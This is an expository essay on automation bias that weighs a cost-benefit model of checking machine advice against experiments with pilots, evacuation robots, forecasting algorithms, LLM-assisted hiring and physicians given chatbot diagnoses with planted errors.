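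Researchers have since tried to supply the missing standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scored the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. By this measure, the best pattern of monitoring was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain as complacency.

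The driver's best habit depends on how reliable the app is, so that standard won't work for the airport. A standard has to fit the task, including the effort of checking and the harm errors can do. Two researchers who weigh that effort differently could disagree about whether the same person was complacent.

The driver also has to ask on the right trips. A driver who asked passengers on 189 trips chosen at random would ask as often as the one who asks at the sign, but would catch about 2 errors instead of 90. The total loss would be about 2,150 minutes, worse than never asking. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people rely on an AI from whether they rely on it in the right cases. It compares their results with those of a rational decision-maker who relies on the AI equally often, so any shortfall comes from relying on it in the wrong cases.

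### Looking without taking it in

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to this kind of objection in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* with a model in which the person, the situation and the automation interact to determine where attention goes. People may look at the other information too rarely, which is the behavior Moray wanted a standard for, or they may look straight at it and not take it in. A standard for how often to look would not excuse the second failure, because the person did look.

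The airport model can include this by dropping the assumption that the driver notices every sign. Suppose the app is wrong on 1 percent of trips and the driver notices only half of the signs. Over 10,000 trips, the driver now follows 55 wrong routes instead of 10, and in 45 of those cases the sign was in plain view. The driver has saved about 95 minutes of asking and lost 900 minutes to wrong routes. Nobody who compared those times would choose to miss the signs if reading them took no effort.

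However, reading a sign takes some attention, and a busy person who gives less attention to a reliable machine may be using their attention well. Someone still has to judge how much attention the sign deserved, which is another form of Moray's question. The attention model persuasively explains how a person can make a commission error without deciding to trust the machine, but it does not by itself show that the person's attention was in the wrong place.

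The review also reports that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. People may still be weighing the time a check takes against how often the machine fails, even though we would expect a warning that it can fail to make them check more. The warning changes neither the time nor the failure rate, so people who already expected occasional failures would have no new reason to check. Evidence that someone looked at the right instrument and still did not know what it showed would be much harder to explain this way.

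People's own accounts suggest that they sometimes choose to check a machine's work less closely and sometimes do so without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines how people oversee AI agents, participants described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They skimmed summaries, and some approved commands without examining them, partly to save effort for other things. Some also described lapses they hadn't noticed at the time, so they can hardly have weighed the costs. Self-reports can't establish how common such lapses are.

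### What the model predicts

If people respond sensibly to evidence and consequences, five predictions follow. Each prediction keeps the other numbers the same as in the original example.

- People will follow more wrong advice when errors are rare. If the app is wrong on fewer than about 1 trip in 1,700, the chance of an error at the sign falls below 5 percent, and even a driver who has read it should carry on.
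- They will follow more wrong advice when checking is costly. If the driver had to pull over and phone the airport, and this took 10 minutes, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The sign produces only 48.
- They will follow more wrong advice when they lack local knowledge. Suppose that 90 percent of wrong routes clash with an experienced driver's memory of the airport, and 5 percent of right ones do. A clash raises the chance of an error from 1 percent to about 15, so this driver should ask before any sign appears. A clash and a sign together raise it to about 94 percent, if the two are independent. A newcomer has only the sign.
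- They will catch more errors when the cue is plain. A cue that appears on 90 percent of wrong routes but also on 30 percent of right ones raises the chance of an error from 1 percent to only 3. The dirt road near Denver was probably a weak cue of this kind, at least until the mud was visible.
- They will catch more errors when the same error repeats. A driver whom the app sent to the cargo site last week might reasonably put the chance of a repeat at 50 percent, and should ask before setting off.

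Designers might help by making a machine's advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. On this view, an explanation of the AI's answer will do little if working through it takes as much effort as doing the task alone. The words "Cargo Building" in large type on the route preview might help the airport driver more than a paragraph about traffic conditions, because the driver could check the destination at a glance instead of spending a minute on it. If the glance took three seconds, the threshold would fall to 0.25 percent, and checking would be worthwhile on every trip.

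The attention model shares some of these predictions, since people may also watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. The two models differ most when the contrary evidence is plain, checking is easy and the stakes are high. If people only weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, nearly everyone should catch the error. If attention is the problem, many people will still miss it, especially when they are busy.

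Skitka's experiment comes fairly close to this test. The students followed about two-thirds of their aid's wrong directions despite the accurate gauges on the screen, which somewhat favors the attention model. But the tracking task made the gauges harder to check, and a mistake in a laboratory has little consequence for a student. Other experiments vary these conditions more directly.

### What the model leaves out

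The model uses the same losses for everyone. A driver who stops to question the route may also risk a complaint, as the Staten Island driver said he feared. If that risk feels as bad as losing 9 minutes, asking is like losing 10 minutes in all, and the threshold is 50 percent, again just above the probability the sign produces. Pay can have the same effect. If the fare covers most of the extra driving and the driver loses only 2 minutes of unpaid time on a wrong trip, the threshold is also 50 percent. The passenger who misses a flight would prefer a much lower threshold.

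Blame matters too, particularly when there is nobody to ask. A driver who follows the app to the wrong place can blame the app, but one who leaves a correct route has no such excuse. Suppose the embarrassment or penalty for wrongly leaving the route is as bad as losing another 20 minutes. The driver should then stay on the route until the chance of an error is about 67 percent, instead of 50. Between those two figures, an observer would see the driver follow advice that was probably wrong, even though the driver had judged the odds correctly.

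*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a more general version of the problem. A rational worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result, while the employer cares about the outcome and bears only part of the worker's effort. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds on 75 percent of tasks and the AI on 65 percent. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12.

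Suppose a worker cannot spot the AI's errors, and the effort of doing the task by hand counts as a loss of 2.5. Doing the work by hand is then worth 2.0 to the worker, while accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth 3.1 because it takes no effort. For the employer, the same switch lowers the value of the work from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker is right about the AI's accuracy and has no bias in its favor, so correcting the worker's beliefs would change nothing, but giving the worker a larger share in the gains and losses might.

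Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in people's ability to check can produce abrupt differences in behavior. The driver's model has a similar jump, since a driver who needs 9 minutes to check should do so at the sign and one who needs 10 should not. Lijo found much the same all-or-nothing pattern in an experiment with AI reviewers when the reviewer had the true error rate. So when some people in a workplace check everything and others check nothing, the two groups may not differ much in character.

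Divided attention is harder to add, because it affects both what the driver sees and what the driver gives up by checking. Jokinen and colleagues (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, note that people can see only a small part of a scene accurately at once. They argue that drivers decide when to switch tasks by considering the probable consequences. In an earlier model they cite, drivers' glances away from the road last between half a second and a second and a half on average, depending on the traffic. A driver merging near an airport may have good reason to watch the next car instead of the signs, but the airport model has no term for the benefit of avoiding a crash.

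A single error rate is another simplification. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that what looks like complacency may come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and a person's use of a computer's help can depend on the details of each case. Suppose that one trip in ten takes place during roadworks, and that the app is wrong on 9.1 percent of those trips and 0.1 percent of all others. The average is still 1 percent, but a researcher who knew only that figure would misjudge drivers in both situations. A driver who sees orange cones on the way in should ask the passenger immediately, while one who sees none can relax.

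The model also takes the driver's estimate of the error rate as given, without explaining how people form such estimates. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that people get accurate information about an AI only when they verify its answers, and that using the answers unchecked gives them a noisier, overly favorable impression. That assumption is too pessimistic for the drive to the airport, because a driver who follows a wrong route soon notices that it hasn't led to the terminal. It is more plausible for a doctor who accepts a wrong reading of a scan and never learns what happened to the patient.

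## Experiments with simulators, robots and chatbots

Researchers can test parts of the airport model in experiments, where they control how often a machine errs and how clear the evidence against it is. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of their aid's wrong directions, which could have an innocent explanation under the model. They also had to track a moving target, and perhaps they neglected the gauges to track it better.

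Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between students with the aid and students without it. The two groups also reported equal effort and found the task equally difficult. With about 40 students in each group, the study could have missed a small improvement, but any attention the aided students took from the gauges does not seem to have helped them much elsewhere.

The unaided students outperformed the aided ones only on the events on which the aid failed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version of the experiment, is easy to misread because its summary gives the result without this restriction.

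### Students and pilots at the controls

Students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, while those who guessed that it gave more wrong directions made fewer. The model predicts that people who expect more errors will check more, but students may also have guessed higher because they had caught more of the wrong directions.

Skitka then tested whether people overlook the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student answered 18 versions, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges. They mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer.

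Another 130 students answered similar questions about an overheating car or nuclear reactor. This time one source recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, and the other showed nothing wrong. The students again had no general preference for the computer, but they tended to favor whichever source recommended action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. In the flying task, the aid's wrong directions always called for an action, while the gauges often called for none. So some of the commission errors there may reflect a preference for acting, whatever the source of the advice.

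Skitka concluded that the students in the flying task had probably failed to look at the other instruments. The written scenarios support this only indirectly, because they gave students both indications in a paragraph, with a reliability figure for each, and the students didn't have to search for information or track a target. Their answers show that people can weigh two sources sensibly when given both, but the students in the flying task could have looked at the other instruments and still taken in very little.

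Professional pilots made commission errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of planes with computerized cockpits fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one of these failures, a false engine fire alert on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them identify a real fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

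Moray's objection has less force here because the pilots supplied the standard themselves. When they wrote down their rule, they presumably knew that a fire feels more urgent in a cockpit than on a questionnaire, and that ignoring a real one could be disastrous.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might sincerely report having seen other signs of fire. Drivers may similarly misremember what they saw before a wrong turn, even when they have no motive to lie.

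The false fire message has the same weakness as the wrong directions in Skitka's experiment, because there is no count of how often pilots without the alert system would have made the same mistake. Aviation Today cites a separate study that compared two kinds of equipment. In that study, 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed problems automatically. The difference is large, but the magazine does not give the number of crews.

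Skitka tested 144 students and found that 48 pairs did no better than 48 students working alone. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, though the copilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Overall, the students followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directions and missed 1.85 of six events that the aid did not announce. People often put in less effort when they share a task, so each student may have relied on the other as well as on the aid. *Aircrews and automation bias* reports that the errors and the false memories connected with the engine fire also persisted in professional crews.

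### Following a robot after seeing it fail

Skitka's students had little to lose by following bad advice. Paul Robinette and his colleagues at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) wanted to know what people would do if they thought they were in danger. GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room to fill out a survey. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

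Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. The team also tested more obvious failures on fewer people. In some tests the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In others it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives the totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left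 through the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 11 of 16 who followed it in the additional tests.

It is less clear that the 26 people in the main experiment made a mistake. The robot pointed them to a real exit, and the hallway they knew was full of smoke. Its earlier failure was in finding a conference room, which is only weak evidence about whether an emergency robot can find the way out. The researchers had also asked the volunteers at the start to follow it, and people in a university study may assume that nobody will let them get hurt. The dark room is a much better example of a commission error, but few people faced it.

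The experiment had no comparison group without a robot. GTRI notes that people leaving a building sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits and go out through the entrance they know. Only three of the 42 people in this experiment used the familiar way out, so the robot probably changed where people went. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a smoke alarm went off unexpectedly during a study and a robot offered to lead people to a more distant, less familiar exit. About 95 percent followed it.

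Members of the same team got a very different result in an on-screen experiment. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online workers to find their way out of two mazes. Before each maze, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit, some wandered for a minute and a half before finding it, and some stopped at a dead end. Each robot performed the same way in both mazes, but the workers did not know this in advance.

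One version offered a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. The other asked people to act as if they were escaping from a building in an emergency, with 60 seconds to get out. The last two columns of the table include only people who had chosen the robot for the first maze.

| Version | Chose the robot at first | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
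| $1 bonus | 85% | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Simulated emergency | 70% | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

In both versions, the number of people who said they trusted the robot fell by about half after bad guidance. When only a bonus was at stake, most people still used the robot again, including many who said they did not trust it. Several were curious, and others thought a bad guide was better than none. In the simulated emergency, about half stopped using the robot after one failure. They were right, because a robot that had failed once would fail again, and the instructions had said that about half of people survived without a robot.

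Half of the online workers abandoned a bad guide, while everyone in the smoky hallway followed one, and it is hard to say why. The online workers had to decide explicitly whether to use the robot, just after a survey had asked whether they trusted it. In the hallway the robot was already pointing, and following it may have taken the least thought. The online robots had also failed at the same task they were about to repeat. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so any of them could explain the difference.

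People also have to recognize a failure before they can react to it. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot bump into a wall repeatedly and did not realize it was stuck. The researchers dropped both designs, so the experiments measure how people respond to fairly obvious failures. Subtler failures might have deterred fewer people.

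### Why people abandon some algorithms and prefer others

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) explain the term with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug this off if they had made the decision themselves. They suggest that if a GPS device had made it, many people would be reluctant to use the device again in a similar situation. Their five experiments tested whether people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

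In the first experiment, 361 participants played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well business school students had done, using application data such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, another saw how their own had turned out, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

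The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Injured pride can't be the whole explanation, because the result held in another experiment where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Rejecting an algorithm can also make forecasts less accurate outside the laboratory. A review of 136 studies of human health and behavior, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average.

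These participants were not catching errors in the sense that matters for automation bias, because they knew nothing about the students that the model did not and had to accept or reject all ten forecasts before seeing any of them. A driver whom the app has sent to the cargo site can stop trusting its airport directions and still use it everywhere else. The experiment did not let participants distrust the model selectively in this way. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

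*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that other researchers have read too much into the 2015 result. It concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, but others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In the paper's own experiments, laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This was true for estimates about an image, forecasts of which songs would be popular, and even forecasts of romantic attraction, where one might expect people to prefer human advice.

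An algorithm may be more accurate than a person, so giving it more weight is not necessarily overreliance. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, and Logg and colleagues report that this made them less accurate.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. People may start out willing to take an algorithm's advice and become less willing after watching it make mistakes. The alternative also matters, since the preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice that most of Dietvorst's participants faced. The form of the decision may matter too, because someone who can move partway toward an algorithm's estimate risks less than someone who must hand over ten decisions at once.

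Task difficulty also matters. Science 2.0's *What Skynet?* (2021) describes a study in which 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds, with suggestions from an algorithm and from a group of other people. As the crowds got larger, participants became more likely to follow the algorithm. Aaron Schecter of the University of Georgia, one of the researchers, noted that people expect computers to be good at counting, so the result may not carry over to tasks they expect computers to do badly.

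It is reasonable to rely more on a machine as a task gets harder if one's own judgment worsens faster than the machine's. But people then defer most when they are least able to tell that the machine is wrong. A person who misjudges a crowd of 15 by half will probably notice on a second look, but could easily miss the same error with a crowd of 5,000.

Robinette's hallway experiment only partly fits this account. The volunteers had a hard task, with smoke, an alarm and little time, and they had no forecast of their own to fall back on. But half of them had just watched the robot fail, and Dietvorst's findings suggest that at least some of those volunteers would abandon it.

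### Advice from current AI systems

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an incentivized experiment in which people received advice in an uncertain situation. Knowing that the advice came from an AI was enough to make them rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, and this frequently hurt other people as well as themselves. This result is closer to automation bias than Logg's finding of a preference is, because these participants had evidence against the advice. It concerns the effect of the label "AI," so it does not depend on how capable a particular model is.

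Language models can also give reasons for their advice, which the aid in Skitka's experiment could not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether such reasons help people spot mistakes. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers, and the AI was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined whether hiring the candidate was the right decision. The AI never received the personality rating. Participants didn't have it for the first 20 candidates but did for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. The rating was a very simple form of local knowledge. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without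 the rating but less accurate than people with it.

For each candidate, participants first decided on their own and then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a short version of the AI's reasoning, and the third also saw a long version. The last column of the table gives the percentage-point increase in the accuracy of final decisions once participants had the personality rating.

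| AI reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, without the rating | Agreed with AI, with the rating | Gain in accuracy from the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

People in all three groups agreed with the AI less when they had information it lacked, and their decisions improved a good deal. But those who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more than those who didn't, and they gained less from the rating. The long version of the reasoning was no more persuasive than the short one.

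The effect on accuracy is small. The gap between 18.2 and 15.0 points comes to about two-thirds of one decision out of 20, or about 5 cents in pay. Worse use of the rating may not explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues note that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so the groups that saw it had less room to gain. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of overreliance, because the AI was often right.

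The result is consistent with the theory that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. Participants only needed to work out how much the personality rating should change the decision, and the AI's reasoning could not help with that because it covered only education and experience. An explanation that listed what the AI had not considered might work better, but this experiment did not test one. Results elsewhere are mixed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

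### What makes people check more

Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable for their performance in the simulator as a remedy for automation bias, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students. These people may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case an employer who announced a new accountability policy would not get the same result.

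What people feel accountable for also matters. The Staten Island driver testified that he worried about complaints if he left the app's route. Being held more accountable for leaving the route would presumably have made him follow the app more closely.

Instructions have had mixed success in reducing automation bias. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka told one group of students that they could verify the aid's directions and another that they must. A third group also learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directions, students followed an average of 3.84 in the first group, 3.31 in the second and 2.59 in the third. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction made no difference.

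The training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because nothing reminds people of the lesson when the aid is silent. *Aircrews and automation bias* found no effect on professional crews from either the training or the prompts. The experiments do not show why students benefited and pilots did not, though pilots may already have known most of what the training covered.

Another proposal is to make people answer before they see the machine's advice, so that they have to think about the problem. All of Chen's participants did this. When they had the most important piece of information and the AI didn't, they still agreed with the AI in about 80 percent of their final decisions. Since nobody saw the advice first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. It does show that people can be too ready to give up a view they have already formed.

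Reminders that AI can be wrong have worked better. Vicente and Matute asked people to classify images of tissue samples with help from an AI that consistently made one type of mistake. The disease, the images and the AI were all fictitious. In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, another read that it was right 80 percent of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The group told how often the AI was wrong was less likely to follow its wrong suggestions than the group told how often it was right.

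The airport model does not easily explain this result. The two statements give the same error rate, so a person who only compared that rate with the effort of checking should have responded to both the same way. Perhaps the word "wrong" drew attention to the possibility of a mistake, or people did not do the subtraction. The effect may also depend on the task. Vicente and Matute mention earlier research in which either statement made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

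Their second experiment used a general warning about AI errors and biases. People who saw it were less likely to keep making the AI's type of mistake after they stopped using the AI. The third experiment added a group that worked without the AI from the start. Despite the warning, people with the AI made more errors than this group. A hospital whose AI had this effect would do better to switch it off than to improve the warning.

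A warning can also make people reject good advice, which matters a lot with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake. Skitka's students earned course credit, and Chen's participants could lose 7.5 cents on a decision. When Robinette and colleagues offered a bonus in the maze experiment, only about half of the participants said money was their main motivation. The rest cared most about time or fun. A person who follows a bad robot out of curiosity has not misjudged it. The researchers concluded that small payments may be a poor way to study trust in risky situations.

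Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful. The simulated emergency led more people to abandon a bad robot than the bonus did. But nobody in the main hallway experiment abandoned theirs, even though those volunteers had the most reason to think they were in danger. High stakes usually come with time pressure, which makes checking harder.

Laboratory tasks also prevent people from using much of what they know from experience. Vicente and Matute invented their disease partly to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, but this rules out the kind of knowledge that would let a driver recognize the road to the cargo site. Chen's participants did have knowledge that the AI lacked, but it appeared as a number on the screen, with a notice that the AI did not have it. A driver has to realize without any notice that the app is missing something, so in that respect errors may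 have been easier to catch in the experiment than they are at work.

The machines in these experiments also fail far more often than most people would tolerate in a product. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in a little over an hour, and Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong on one case in five. Researchers need frequent errors because experiments are too short to observe rare ones. If people check less when errors are rare, as the airport model predicts, the experiments may underestimate the share of wrong advice that people follow in ordinary life.

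These experiments may make the machines look less useful than they are. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 94 percent of events when it worked and 47 percent when it failed. Students without the aid responded correctly to about 82 percent and 99 percent of the same two sets of events. If those rates held, the aid would increase the number of correct responses as long as it failed on fewer than about 20 percent of events.

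The rates would probably change. If only one event in 1,000 were a failure, students might stop looking at the gauges and miss every failure, which in a real cockpit could include an engine fire. They would still respond correctly to about 94 percent of all events.

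## Trials in which doctors were given wrong advice

Medical trials provide the clearest measurements of automation bias because a scan or written case usually has a known answer, so researchers can tell which advice was wrong. They can also plant errors, show the same ones to every doctor, and compare specialists with trainees.

Medical staff can make the same kinds of commission errors as drivers. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a mix-up between Dilantin, a seizure drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem as the right drug in the ordering system. A nurse then noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet did not match a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, and trusted the display. Clearer handwriting might not have helped, because the nurse had already seen the conflict.

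### The record before chatbots

Early medical research examined simpler decision aids, such as alerts in prescribing software. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies selected from 13,821 papers in several fields. Most research showed that the aids improved performance overall. But a pooled analysis found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, according to a 2026 summary of the review. This increase is relative, so doctors who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong would get about 25 wrong. For a more direct measure, PSQH cites the review's finding that clinicians dropped a correct decision of their own in favor of wrong advice between 6 and 11 percent of the time.

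*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

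The last column of the table is calculated from the other two by applying each group's rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the second set.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

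Someone who copied every suggestion would have been correct on 70 percent of the 40 images. The two less experienced groups did worse, because they changed about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected no more than a quarter of the wrong ones. The very experienced group scored only slightly higher than 70 percent.

These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice, because no radiologist rated the images without a suggestion. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. For example, if they would have been correct on 60 percent of the images alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20.

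The effect may also have little to do with machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### A trial with doctors trained in AI

A chatbot can give a doctor a fluent argument for a diagnosis, and that may be harder to dismiss than a number on a scale. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt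 them and how to evaluate their output.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. A random half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations for the same cases, but the researchers had put errors into three of them. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

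The doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and could check a recommendation against the facts of the case, their own knowledge and conventional diagnostic resources. The patients were fictitious, so the doctors could not examine them. In the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers judged the planned errors to be subtle but serious, and ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The trial had no third group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show how often doctors reach the right diagnosis on these cases by themselves.

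Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. Doctors earned one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three, and one for each correct finding for or against it. They earned 18 points for naming the best diagnosis as the most likely, or 9 for naming a reasonable alternative. Each suggested next step earned one point, up to three. The main score, a percentage of the available points, therefore depended heavily on which diagnosis a doctor chose as most likely. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration, gave only 2 points for the best diagnosis.

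| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the simple differences between the averages, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain either set of differences, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the true effect on the main score could be anything from moderate to very large. The trial planted errors in only three cases, so it provides little evidence about other mistakes a chatbot might make.

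The averages cover all six cases, including three on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point overall difference means a difference of about 28 points on the other three. If the errors also had no effect on the 30 percent or so of doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, the loss on those cases among doctors who did was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, but they show that averaging over sound and flawed advice can greatly understate the effect of the flawed advice.

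Like the mammogram experiment, this trial compared wrong advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to the good advice helping. A separate trial suggests that this help may have been small. Sánchez reports that 50 American-style attending and resident physicians scored a median of 76 percent on complex cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

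That result also suggests underreliance, because the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that did much better than they did. They may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. The doctors in Pakistan read recommendations that the researchers had prepared, so they may have benefited more from good advice than the physicians who had to write their own prompts.

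### A warning light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They recruited 72 AI-trained doctors to judge six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups could see the same flawed advice, but one group also received a nudge, a change in how the advice appeared that left doctors free to follow or reject it.

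The nudge had two parts. The first showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a colored traffic light rating the particular recommendation. According to the registered plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each give a confidence score for the recommendation. The light would be red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

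The plan gave doctors about 75 minutes and access to conventional diagnostic resources. Each case included the patient's history, physical examination findings and first laboratory results. The researchers generated the recommendations in advance, so doctors could not ask ChatGPT to justify or revise its answer. Reviewers scored the differential diagnosis (the list of possible explanations), the evidence for and against each explanation, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in.

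Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so it probably helped, but the benefit could be very small. Doctors received both parts of the nudge together, so this comparison can't show which part mattered.

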